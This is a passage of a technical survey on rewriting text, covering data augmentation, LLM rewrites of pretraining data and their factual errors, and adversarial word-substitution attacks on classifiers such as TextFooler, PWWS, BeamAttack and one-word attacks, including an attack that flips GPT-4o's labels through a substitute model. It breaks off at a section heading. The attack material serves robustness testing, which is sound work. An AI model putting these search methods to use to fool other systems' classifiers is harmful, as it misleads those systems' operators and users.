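| 5 to 20 examples of every label | One to five LLM paraphrases per example |
| 30 to 100 examples of every label | Word insertion, or back-translation through several languages |
| Thousands of examples, few classes, roughly balanced | No augmentation |
| Thousands of examples, but only 20 to 250 in some classes | Copies of the rare examples, then back-translations of them |
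| A handful of examples in one class and hundreds in others | More real examples of the rare class |
| Few labelled texts but many unlabelled ones | Consistency training, as in UDA |
| Labels that depend on grammar or style | No paraphrasing |
| Labels attached to particular words | Paraphrases that copy those words exactly, with the labels realigned |

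## Rewriting documents to train language models

During pretraining, a language model learns from huge amounts of text by predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The text has no labels, so rewriting it can't make a label wrong, the way it can in a classifier's training set. But if the rewriter adds a false statement, the model may learn it.

Developers rewrite pretraining text because larger models need more good text, and people don't write it fast enough. Repeating the same text helps at first, then less and less. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, imitated this shortage by giving a model with 400 million parameters only 0.8 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of the recommended amount. The model stopped improving after 10.9 billion tokens of training, or about 14 passes through the text. Its accuracy then matched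 that of a model trained once on 6.6 billion different tokens. With rewrites added, the model kept improving until 48 billion tokens, and its accuracy matched that of training on 34.1 billion different ones.

Rewriting takes computing time that developers could use for training instead. To account for this, *RePro* (2025), an earlier paper by Yu and Xiong, trained a model without rewrites for longer, matching the computing time of rewriting and training combined. This model used the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion. The model trained with rewrites still did better in all five categories of test.

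### The first recipe

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced a method called WRAP, which later work has mostly extended. It has four steps:

1. Take passages of up to 300 tokens from C4, a large and untidy collection of web pages. With longer passages, the rewriter often lost information.
2. Prompt a small LLM, Mistral-7B, to rewrite each passage in a chosen style. The four styles are simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and scholarly, or as questions and answers.
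3. Mix the rewrites with the originals in equal amounts, so that the new model also learns to handle typos and odd formatting.
4. Pretrain the new model on the mixture.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and their rewrites, averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding. Without rewrites it averaged 47.4%, and doubling the real text barely changed the score (47.3%). Maini and colleagues estimate that WRAP makes pretraining about three times faster. They also conclude that rewrites can't add new knowledge, because the facts still come from the original pages.

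One of their results makes this doubtful. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and training on rewrites alone raised the score from 34.1% to 44.0%. Maini and colleagues suggest that Mistral corrected misconceptions as it rewrote. If so, the rewrites were more accurate than the web pages but not faithful to them, and the new model learned something from Mistral that the pages did not contain.

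To look for such additions, the researchers compared the sentence embeddings of 1,000 originals with those of their rewrites and found high similarity. But they first removed outliers, which probably included the worst rewrites. Sentence similarity also misses small factual changes.

Maini and colleagues also tested synonym replacement and random deletion. Both did much worse than LLM rewrites, even though such methods can rival LLM paraphrases for training small classifiers. The model in this test trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens about ten times, so changing a few words per sentence may have been too little to make each pass useful.

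### Changing the words or the format

A paraphrase and a list of questions and answers can contain the same facts but not be equally useful for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares such formats and uses the best ones to build a dataset, FinePhrase. Each of the paper's models had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 21 billion tokens. Half of the tokens came from FineWeb-HQ, a selection of educational web pages. Gemma 3 1B, an LLM with a billion parameters, produced the other half by rewriting pages from the same selection.

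The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, out of 100. They are low because the models are small and briefly trained.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ, no rewrites | 11.82 |
| With summaries | 13.01 |
| With Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| DCLM, another web collection, no rewrites | 13.77 |
| With tutorials | 14.30 |
| With lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
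| With varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| With tables, each followed by a question | 14.83 |
| With maths problems and solutions | 15.31 |

Paraphrasing FineWeb-HQ raised the score by 1.32 points but left it 0.63 below DCLM. Switching from FineWeb-HQ to DCLM would therefore have raised the score more, without any rewriting. DCLM's lead over the paraphrased data is small, since repeating a run with different random choices changed the score by 0.16 to 0.49 points.

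The results for tutorials suggest that paraphrasing DCLM itself would not have raised the score further. Adding tutorials based on FineWeb-HQ to FineWeb-HQ raised the score from 11.82 to 14.30, but adding tutorials based on DCLM to DCLM gave 13.69, no better than DCLM alone. Tutorials based on DCLM scored 14.77 when the other half of the training text was FineWeb-HQ. Part of that gain may come from combining two collections, but the main results don't include a mixture of the two without rewrites for comparison.

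The comparison between formats has fewer confounds, because the source, the rewriter and the other half of the training text stayed the same. Models trained on text rewritten as maths problems scored 2.17 points higher than models trained on paraphrases, which was a bigger gain than paraphrases had given over the source text.

Some of the advantage comes from practice at the kind of task in the benchmarks. With a better rewriter, SmolLM2, the table format scored 18.72 points above DCLM on SQuAD v2, a reading test in which the model answers questions about a passage. That difference alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the same format scored lower than DCLM, 7.66 against 9.25. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with data that resembles the tests.

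They also searched for test questions that had leaked into the training text. The rewritten collections had 735 matching documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 for the web pages. This is weak evidence of less leakage, because the search finds identical strings of words and rewording breaks those up.

Rewriting can also make usable the text that a quality filter would discard. Tutorials made from the least educational pages, mixed with FineWeb-HQ, scored 12.99, better than FineWeb-HQ alone. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) did the same for a German model small enough to run on a phone, using an LLM to rewrite 84 billion tokens of mediocre text as textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. In a trial, a model trained only on these rewrites did as well as models trained on text that had been better to begin with.

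### Where paraphrase ends

Wikipedia-style rewriting aims for true paraphrase, so the original and the rewrite should entail each other. The original also entails a summary or a list of questions and answers drawn from it, but these don't entail the original because they leave out some of its content.

A maths problem made from a web page is usually not a paraphrase, because it adds information and leaves some out. For example, if a page says that a reservoir holds 40 million litres and supplies three villages, a rewriter could add that the villages use 500,000 litres a day and ask how long a full reservoir would last. The answer, 80 days, is correct, but the rewriter invented the daily use and left out the rest of the page. The highest score in the FinePhrase comparison is therefore evidence for generating exercises from web pages, but only weak evidence about paraphrasing.

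Using both kinds of rewriting may still be worthwhile. Yu and Xiong combined paraphrases with reformatted versions, mostly questions and answers, and closed 79% of the gap between repeating scarce text and having plenty of fresh text. Paraphrases alone closed 29% and reformatted versions alone 41%. On HellaSwag, where the structured formats of Niklaus and colleagues were weak, leaving out the paraphrases lowered the score by 3.5 percentage points, while leaving out the reformatted versions lowered it by only 0.4.

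### How much to rewrite, and with what

Studies disagree about the best share of rewritten text and the size of LLM needed to write it. Many of them measure loss, the average surprise of a model at each token in a text it hasn't trained on:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better.

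In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, but a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when there was plenty of training data.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, made a dataset called BeyondWeb and described it in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). The company trained models with 8 billion parameters on a mixture of 40% rewrites and 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. They averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% with RedPajama alone. But the company made the rewrites from a different and better collection, which it had filtered by its own methods, so the 7.1-point gain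 can't all be credited to rewriting. The company also found that having an LLM continue web pages was little better than repeating them.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, studied training when real text is extremely scarce. They used 200 million tokens of web text and generated up to 32 rewrites of each document. The rewrites lowered the loss on new web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as starting with 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the rewrites of a document to the original, to form one long "megadoc", raised the equivalent amount of real text to 1.64 times. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original, which is not rewriting, raised it to 1.80 times.

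| Study | Share of rewrites | Size of rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 50%, chosen in advance | 1.8 billion parameters did as well as 7 billion |
| *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* | 40%, chosen in advance | Little gain above 3 billion |
| Kang and colleagues | About 30% was best | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion was no better |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 60% to 80% was best | 1 billion was enough for most prompts |
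| Kim and colleagues | 75% to 90% was best | Used 8 billion |

The best share probably depends on how much fresh text is available. Kang and colleagues had plenty, so each rewrite replaced a page the model had never processed. Kim and colleagues would otherwise have repeated the same 200 million tokens, and even a mediocre rewrite is better than a thirtieth repetition. The test matters too, because Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks that were mostly questions, which favour text in question format, while Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text. The figure of 30% is also approximate, because their detailed search tried 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

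The studies agree that the rewriter need not be one of the largest models. With maths problems, Niklaus and colleagues scored 13.80 using a rewriter of 270 million parameters, 15.31 with 1 billion and 14.76 with 27 billion. One complicated prompt, which had the rewriter plan before writing, benefited from 4 billion. Kang and colleagues' preference for 8 billion over 3 billion may be due to their use of unfiltered web pages, which are harder to tidy up than the educational pages of FineWeb-HQ. Their test of rewriters was also short, at 5 billion training tokens per model.

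Variety seems to matter more than size. Niklaus and colleagues compared maths problems produced by two rewriters with 1.7 billion parameters each. In a sample of 1,000, Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:".

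### Facts in one wording

Rewriting can also determine whether a model is able to use a fact it has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with 100,000 invented people, so the model could not have learned the answers from other sources. Each person had a six-sentence biography giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers pretrained a small model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

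| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The model with one biography per person had memorised the text. When it reached a fact in a biography, it predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. It could also answer nearly all the questions it had trained on, so it had learned the question format. But it couldn't recall a fact when given only the name of a person who wasn't in those questions.

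To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal values at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one wording of each biography, the classifier could rarely identify the employer until just before the biography named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details rather than to the name alone, roughly as "someone born on this date who studied at this university works for Meta". A question contains only the name, so it lacks those details. When the model had been trained on five wordings of each biography with the sentences shuffled, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly immediately after the name.

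Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their words. Synonym substitution changes only the words, so it would probably be a poor choice for this purpose.

The experiment exaggerates the problem for well-known facts, which the web already repeats in many wordings. Rewriting should matter most for a fact that appears on a single page. Even then, rewriting may be less necessary than the 9.7% figure suggests, because adding varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy to 86.6% when each biography had a single wording. This is another reason to expect question formats to work well.

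*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese LLM with a trillion parameters, tests rewriting on real facts. It reports how accurately an early version of the model answered SimpleQA's factual questions after further training on encyclopedia text.

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 each | 28.94% |

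All three versions involve about the same amount of training, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. But 3.63 of the 5.18 points came from replacing the original with a single rewrite and repeating that ten times. Variety added only 1.55 points, and without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of that is chance. This differs from the biography experiment, where nearly all of the gain depended on variety. Perhaps the Kimi model had already been trained on most of the facts in other wordings, and the rewrite helped by stating them more plainly. The rewrites may also have included facts missing from the originals. In practice the developers rewrote each collection at most twice.

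### Errors from the rewriter

No one can read billions of rewritten documents, so developers try to prevent errors and then check samples. One precaution is to keep the passages short. The Kimi developers divided long documents into passages of about 256 tokens and gave the rewriter the preceding text as context. They compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source, but they still list factual accuracy as an unsolved problem.

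Yu and Xiong instead trained the rewriter to be faithful. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. For paraphrases, the part of the reward for faithfulness is

r(x, x′) = 1[BERTScore(x, x′) ≥ 0.65] · 1[same structure] · 1[length of x′ / length of x ≤ 1.25].

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so failing any of the three loses the whole reward. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words in two texts, and a small LLM judges the structure. The length limit discourages additions. For questions and answers, where the structure has to change, another small LLM judges whether the answer is correct and supported by the source.

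Before training, the billion-parameter rewriter produced faithful questions and answers only 34.8% of the time. Training it for quality and usefulness without the faithfulness reward raised this to 55.0%, and training it with the full reward raised it to 96.1%. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because the same judge gave the rewards and measured the result. A separate check of names showed a smaller gain, with the share of outputs that kept more than 80% of the names rising from 62% to 76%.

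Faithful rewrites also trained better models. Rewrites produced with the faithfulness reward were worth 5.2 times as much text as repetition, compared with 2.1 times for those produced without it. But Niklaus and colleagues got their best results from small rewriters with no such training, and they note that a well-formatted maths problem may still contain wrong arithmetic. Average benchmark scores can evidently rise while a model learns some false statements, because the benchmarks will cover few of those statements.

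A few false statements matter more in medicine. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) reports an audit of 501 pairs of medical web text and rewrites. An LLM judge flagged invented facts, altered negations and changed clinical relations. The researchers read every pair flagged for invention and found that most of these flags were correct. When a page had little content, the rewriter sometimes made up a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones and in one case reversed a prescribing guideline.

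Someone who reads only the flagged pairs can't find the errors the judge missed, and 501 pairs is a small sample for finding rare errors. An error that affects one document in 1,000 would be absent from a sample of that size about 61% of the time. In a dataset the size of FinePhrase, which has 1.35 billion rewritten documents, the same error would affect more than a million documents.

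## Searching for a rewrite that changes a classifier's answer

Rewriting a trained classifier's inputs can show how far its answers depend on wording. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BERT classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. Random rewording might never produce "spotless". An attack is a harder test because it searches deliberately for words that change the classifier's answer, and developers can run one on their own classifier before anyone else does.

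For a text x that the classifier f gets right, the attack looks for a rewrite x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), and C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) all hold.

A program can check each constraint C, such as "sentence similarity is at least 0.8" or "at most 20% of the words have changed". The constraints only approximate the requirement that the correct label stay the same, so a rewrite can meet all of them and still be invalid.

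### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues built a software library on the observation that every attack has the same four parts:

- The **goal** says what counts as success. It may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer.
- The **source of candidates** supplies the replacement words.
- The **constraints** reject unsuitable rewrites.
- The **search** decides which of the remaining rewrites to try, and in what order.

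They sorted 16 published attacks this way and found that half use the same basic search and six take their candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. Dividing attacks into parts lets a tester change one part at a time to see what made an attack succeed. If a new attack has both a cleverer search and looser constraints, a higher success rate is weak evidence that the search is better.

### TextFooler, step by step

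Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. It needs the classifier's confidence in each label but no access to its internal values. It works as follows:

1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and record how far the confidence in the correct label drops. Sort the words by this drop and leave out stop words such as "the".
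2. **List candidates.** For the top word, take up to 50 of its nearest counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7, and discard those with an unsuitable part of speech.
3. **Try them.** Put each candidate into the sentence. If the sentence similarity is high enough, run the classifier on the result.
4. **Choose one.** If any candidates change the answer, return the one that gives the highest sentence similarity. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

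In symbols, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w),

where p(y | x) is the confidence in the correct label y. If deleting w is enough to change the answer to another label, the rise in that label's confidence is added to the score, which moves w up the ranking.

Take the review "The plot is slow, but the acting saves the film", and suppose that a classifier calls it positive with a confidence of 0.88. These invented figures show the effect of deleting each word that isn't a stop word:

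| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| saves | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| acting | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| film | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.07 |

TextFooler starts with "saves". Suppose the part-of-speech filter removes "safe" and the similarity check removes "economises", leaving three candidates. "Rescues" lowers the confidence to 0.71, "preserves" to 0.66 and "salvages" to 0.58. All are above 0.5, so the answer is still positive, and TextFooler keeps "salvages" and moves on to "acting". Replacing "acting" with "performance" lowers the confidence to 0.46, and "portrayal" lowers it to 0.41. Either would change the answer, so TextFooler returns "performance", which has the higher sentence similarity, even though "portrayal" lowers the confidence further. The result is "The plot is slow, but the performance salvages the film", which the classifier labels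 negative and most readers would still call positive.

In step 3, the similarity check in the published pseudocode compares each new version with the version before it, while the accompanying text describes a comparison with the original. The difference matters when several words change, because a series of small changes can produce a version very different from the original.

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test texts per task. These are their results for BERT:

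| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT was then among the best classifiers available, and older kinds of network did even worse. The fake-news result is an average over both labels, but it was easy to make a real article look fake and much harder to do the reverse.

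### Counting the queries

A query is one run of the classifier. For a 20-word review, TextFooler makes 20 queries to rank the words. If it then has to replace three words and tries 50 candidates for each, the total is

20 + 3 × 50 = 170.

An exhaustive search would have 51 options for each of the 20 words, counting the original, which gives 51²⁰, or about 1.4 × 10³⁴, versions. Even if exactly three words change, there are 1,140 ways to pick them and 125,000 ways to replace them, which gives 142.5 million versions. The measured average of 166 queries is close to 170 partly by luck, since the filters lower the count by removing many candidates, while some reviews raise it by needing more than three changes.

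TextFooler takes little computation because its search is greedy, meaning that it settles each word before moving on and never goes back. It can therefore miss a pair of word changes that have little effect separately but a large effect together. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review, reports a proof that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect on convolutional and recurrent text classifiers, which do not include BERT.

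### Does the order matter?

To test the ranking step, Jin and colleagues chose the words to change at random, keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, had a different idea about ranking. A word may matter a great deal to the classifier and yet have no synonym that does any harm. Their attack, PWWS, therefore finds the most damaging WordNet synonym for every word before it decides on an order. It scores word i as

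H(i) = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ.

Here ΔPᵢ is the drop in confidence that the best synonym causes, and Sᵢ, the saliency, is the drop when an "unknown word" marker replaces the word. The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^Sᵢ. Because a saliency is a difference between two probabilities, the weights don't vary much. Saliencies of 0.33 and 0.14, like the drops for "saves" and "acting", give weights that differ by a factor of e^0.19, or 1.2. In practice, the order therefore depends mostly on ΔPᵢ.

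The next table shows how a convolutional network did on IMDB reviews. Its accuracy before the attacks was 86.55%.

| Attack | Accuracy after | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 45.36% | 22.01% |
| Most damaging synonyms, in sentence order | 10.00% | 15.06% |
| Most damaging synonyms, by saliency | 9.64% | 14.38% |
| PWWS | 5.50% | 3.81% |

Choosing the synonym well accounts for most of the fall in accuracy. Replacing words in a better order mainly reduces the number that have to change, because an attack that can keep replacing words will eventually reach the important ones. Order made a very large difference in the TextFooler experiment because the number of changes was fixed.

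PWWS also replaces names. It swaps each one for the most frequent name of the same type, such as another place, that never occurs in texts with the correct label. This changes the meaning of a news story, though its topic may stay the same.

### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of partly altered texts and combines the best of them, so it can recover from a poor early choice. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which predates TextFooler, uses one that starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one random word replaced. For each replacement, the program takes the word's eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context, and picks the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

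If no copy changes the classifier's answer, the program creates a new generation. It keeps the best copy unchanged. To make each of the others, it draws two parents, favouring those closest to changing the answer, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and replaces one more word. It stops after 20 generations. Each replacement takes four queries, so a generation takes up to 240 and a full search takes nearly 5,000.

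The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. It succeeded only 70% of the time on an entailment task, because the sentences had about nine words and the program could change at most a quarter of them. A greedy version succeeded on 52% of the film reviews, but this comparison overstates the genetic algorithm's advantage because the greedy version picked words at random instead of ranking them. TextFooler, a greedy attack that ranks words, later reached 99.7% on a similar classifier with 5.1% of the words changed.

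Population methods are more useful when the classifier gives only a label. Without a confidence score, an attack can't rank words by importance, because deleting one word usually doesn't change the label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) instead replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that most improve similarity to the original text. Finally, a genetic algorithm improves the remaining substitutions.

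Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, introduced GAversary, a genetic search that chooses replacements to suit the four words on either side. It lowered BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE, the infilling attack from 2020, lowered it to 36.5%. GAversary changed 21% of the words, against 14% for BAE, and didn't have to meet a minimum similarity. The study doesn't include TextFooler, which looks at least as strong. On AG News, GAversary left BERT at 73.2% accuracy, while TextFooler had left another BERT classifier at 12.5%. The two classifiers were trained separately, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

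### Masked-model candidates and beam search

BAE and BERT-Attack keep TextFooler's ranked greedy search but take candidate words from a masked language model. Such a model can produce words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, so these attacks depend heavily on their constraints.

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, combined masked-model candidates with beam search, which keeps the k most promising partial rewrites at each step instead of one. In the example above, a beam of two would have kept both "salvages" and "preserves" while it tried replacements for "acting". BeamAttack expands each partial rewrite with b suggestions from RoBERTa, and may also delete a word or leave it unchanged. It continues until it finds several rewrites that change the classifier's answer, then returns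 the one closest in meaning to the original.

The researchers tested three classifiers on five misinformation tasks, such as spotting rumours and propaganda, and changed the classifier's answer on 97% of the texts. The hardest classifier to fool was a RoBERTa model that already had adversarial training. On propaganda, BERT-Attack succeeded against it 32% of the time with 118 queries per text, and BeamAttack succeeded 97% of the time with 10,287. Many of those extra queries were probably unnecessary. In a trial on 30 texts, a beam of 10 succeeded on 93% with 531 queries per text, and a beam of 20 succeeded on all 30 with 1,334. Widening the beam to 100 increased the number of queries to 16,500 and improved similarity only slightly.

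These success rates need a strong caveat, because human readers judged that only 7% of a sample of BeamAttack's rewrites kept the original meaning. The sample covered one task, and almost all of it came from attacks on the hardest classifier.

### Changing a single word

BeamAttack's successful rewrites most often changed one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024; published in *Expert Systems* in 2025), Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues had noticed the same pattern when they ran three older attacks on BERT. One of these was CLARE, which uses RoBERTa to replace, insert or merge words. The researchers then built an attack that is limited to changing one word.

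| Attack | Success on AG News | One-word share of successes | Success on film reviews | One-word share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| One-word attack | 82.7% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

Multiplying the two film-review figures for TextFooler shows that it could overturn the classifier's answer on 36% of the reviews with a single substitution.

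The same few words kept turning up. Putting "online" into business stories, for example, repeatedly made the classifier file them under technology. To measure this, Xu and colleagues defined the flip capability κ(w) of a word w as the share of correctly classified texts whose answer changes when w replaces some word in them. They also defined a classifier's robustness to single words:

ρ = 1 − (average of κ(w) over the whole vocabulary).

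Computing κ exactly for two datasets took 312 hours on a GPU. On the film reviews, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each change the classifier's answer for at least 12.4% of the texts, and the most powerful 0.1% could do so for up to 49.4%. κ doesn't account for meaning, so it also includes cases where the classifier is right to change its answer, such as when "dreadful" replaces "brilliant".

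The one-word attack estimates κ by a faster method, then tries the 50 words with the highest estimates in every position. Among the versions that change the classifier's answer, it picks one that is fluent and close to the original. The attack counts as a success only if the sentence similarity is above 0.8. The new word doesn't have to be a synonym of the old one, so the results are good evidence that BERT classifiers depend heavily on individual words, but weaker evidence that one synonym is usually enough to change their answers.

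### How the measures mislead

Studies usually report four figures for an attack: the success rate, the accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed and the number of queries. The first two are related. If A is the accuracy before the attack and B the accuracy after it, then

attack success rate = (A − B) / A.

TextFooler's success rate against BERT on the short film reviews is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%. The rate depends on the constraints as much as on the classifier. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, the rate rose to 92.8%. Xu and colleagues required a similarity above 0.8 and got 72.4% with the same attack on their own BERT classifier.

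A low success rate can also make a poor classifier look good. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 57% under attack and another's falls from 60% to 54%. The attack success rates are 40% and 10%, so the second classifier seems far more robust, but it is less accurate both before and after the attack.

Accuracy after an attack avoids that problem but measures robustness to only one attack. Morris and colleagues tried several on a recurrent network that correctly classified 77.3% of film-review sentences. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under HotFlip, which strictly limits its word swaps, 25.5% under BAE and 2.2% under TextFooler. A developer who had run only HotFlip would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

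The share of words changed is normally calculated from successful rewrites only, so an attack that succeeds only on easy texts can appear to need few changes. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), greedy and genetic search used the same kind of synonyms to fool BERT on long film reviews. Greedy search changed 4.49% of the words and genetic search 5.72%, but this favours greedy search only if the two succeeded about equally often. The share also depends on the length of the text, since one word is 5% of a 20-word review and less than 0.5% of a 215-word one.

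Query counts don't include all the computation an attack needs. In the comparison by Singh and colleagues, an attack called A2T needed only 18 queries per review against BERT, but it also uses gradients, which a tester can compute only with access to the classifier's parameters. Against a small convolutional network, GAversary made 92 queries and BAE made 59, but GAversary finished in a tenth of the time because BAE has to run BERT to get its candidates. Query count is the right measure for a service that charges by the call, while time is more relevant for a classifier on one's own computer.

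A developer testing a classifier could reasonably run one synonym attack and one masked-model attack under the same constraints, with a fixed limit on queries, and report all four figures along with those constraints. It is also useful to check which words were replaced and what replaced them. BeamAttack inserted "facts" into 559 texts, which suggests that some of the classifiers treated the word itself as a sign of truthfulness. A developer can act on that more easily than on a success rate. If the attacks find nothing, the classifier may still have weaknesses, because these searches try only a tiny fraction of the possible rewrites.

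### When the classifier is an LLM

Two difficulties with using LLMs as classifiers are that they often return a label without a confidence score, and that the label may not be on the list in the prompt. For example, an LLM asked to choose from labels such as "joy", "love" and "anger" may answer "happy". Under the condition f(x′) ≠ f(x), a change from "joy" to "happy" counts as a successful attack, so a tester should first match such answers to the permitted labels.

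Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, avoided both difficulties by attacking a substitute classifier. They collected the LLM's labels for 50 texts, grouped the texts and labels into three clusters by their embeddings, and trained a small classifier to predict the cluster. They then replaced words with synonyms to push each text towards the most distant cluster. They stopped when the small classifier changed its answer or the similarity to the original fell to 0.94, and sent only the finished rewrite to the LLM.

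One rewrite per text changed the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 an average of 45.5% of the time when they sorted texts into six emotions, and 41.4% of the time for five grades of sentiment. When the researchers sent five rewrites per text and counted a success if any of them changed the answer, both figures rose to about 69%. These rates are surprisingly high for rewrites found by attacking a substitute model, because rewrites that fool one classifier often fail on another. When TextFooler altered IMDB reviews to fool BERT, two older networks still classified about 85% of them correctly.

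The fine-grained labels probably explain part of it. A move from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success, and people would disagree about many such cases. An LLM may also give different answers to the same text, so a tester should first measure how often this happens and subtract it. The best current models are well ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and may be steadier. A test with two clearly distinct labels would be more informative about them.

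### Rewriting whole sentences

Attacks can also paraphrase the entire text. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Bangla sentiment classifiers, using five models and four datasets. All the classifiers had already undergone adversarial training, which makes them harder to fool.

| Attack | Level | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase model | Sentence | 15.3% |
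| Back-translation through English | Sentence | 21.5% |
| TextFooler | Word | 32.1% |
| BAE | Word | 54.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement that sentence-level attacks preserve meaning. A simpler reason is that those attacks made one attempt per text, while TextFooler and BAE tried many candidates and checked how each changed the classifier's confidence. If every paraphrase had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed on 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of the texts. The true figure would be lower, because if one paraphrase of a text fails, the next probably will too, but they do propose sampling several. Two of their three training methods also used only paraphrases or back-translations as extra examples, which prepared the classifiers for sentence-level attacks in particular.

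Even with many attempts, a sentence-level search has less guidance than a word-level one. In a word-level search, the attacker can choose which word to replace by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the classifier's confidence falls. There is no comparable test for choosing which paraphrase to request, so the attacker can only generate a batch of paraphrases and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.

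Successful paraphrases are also harder to interpret than successful single-word substitutions. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", a reader has one change to judge and the developer knows which word caused the error. A paraphrase may change the vocabulary, order and tone together, and any of these could have changed the classifier's answer. Limiting the share of words changed doesn't help, since a good paraphrase may change nearly all of them. The remaining constraint is sentence similarity. Ahmed and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 with no human check, and one of their examples of a successful paraphrase had changed the meaning of the sentence.

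## Whether the rewrites that fool classifiers keep the meaning

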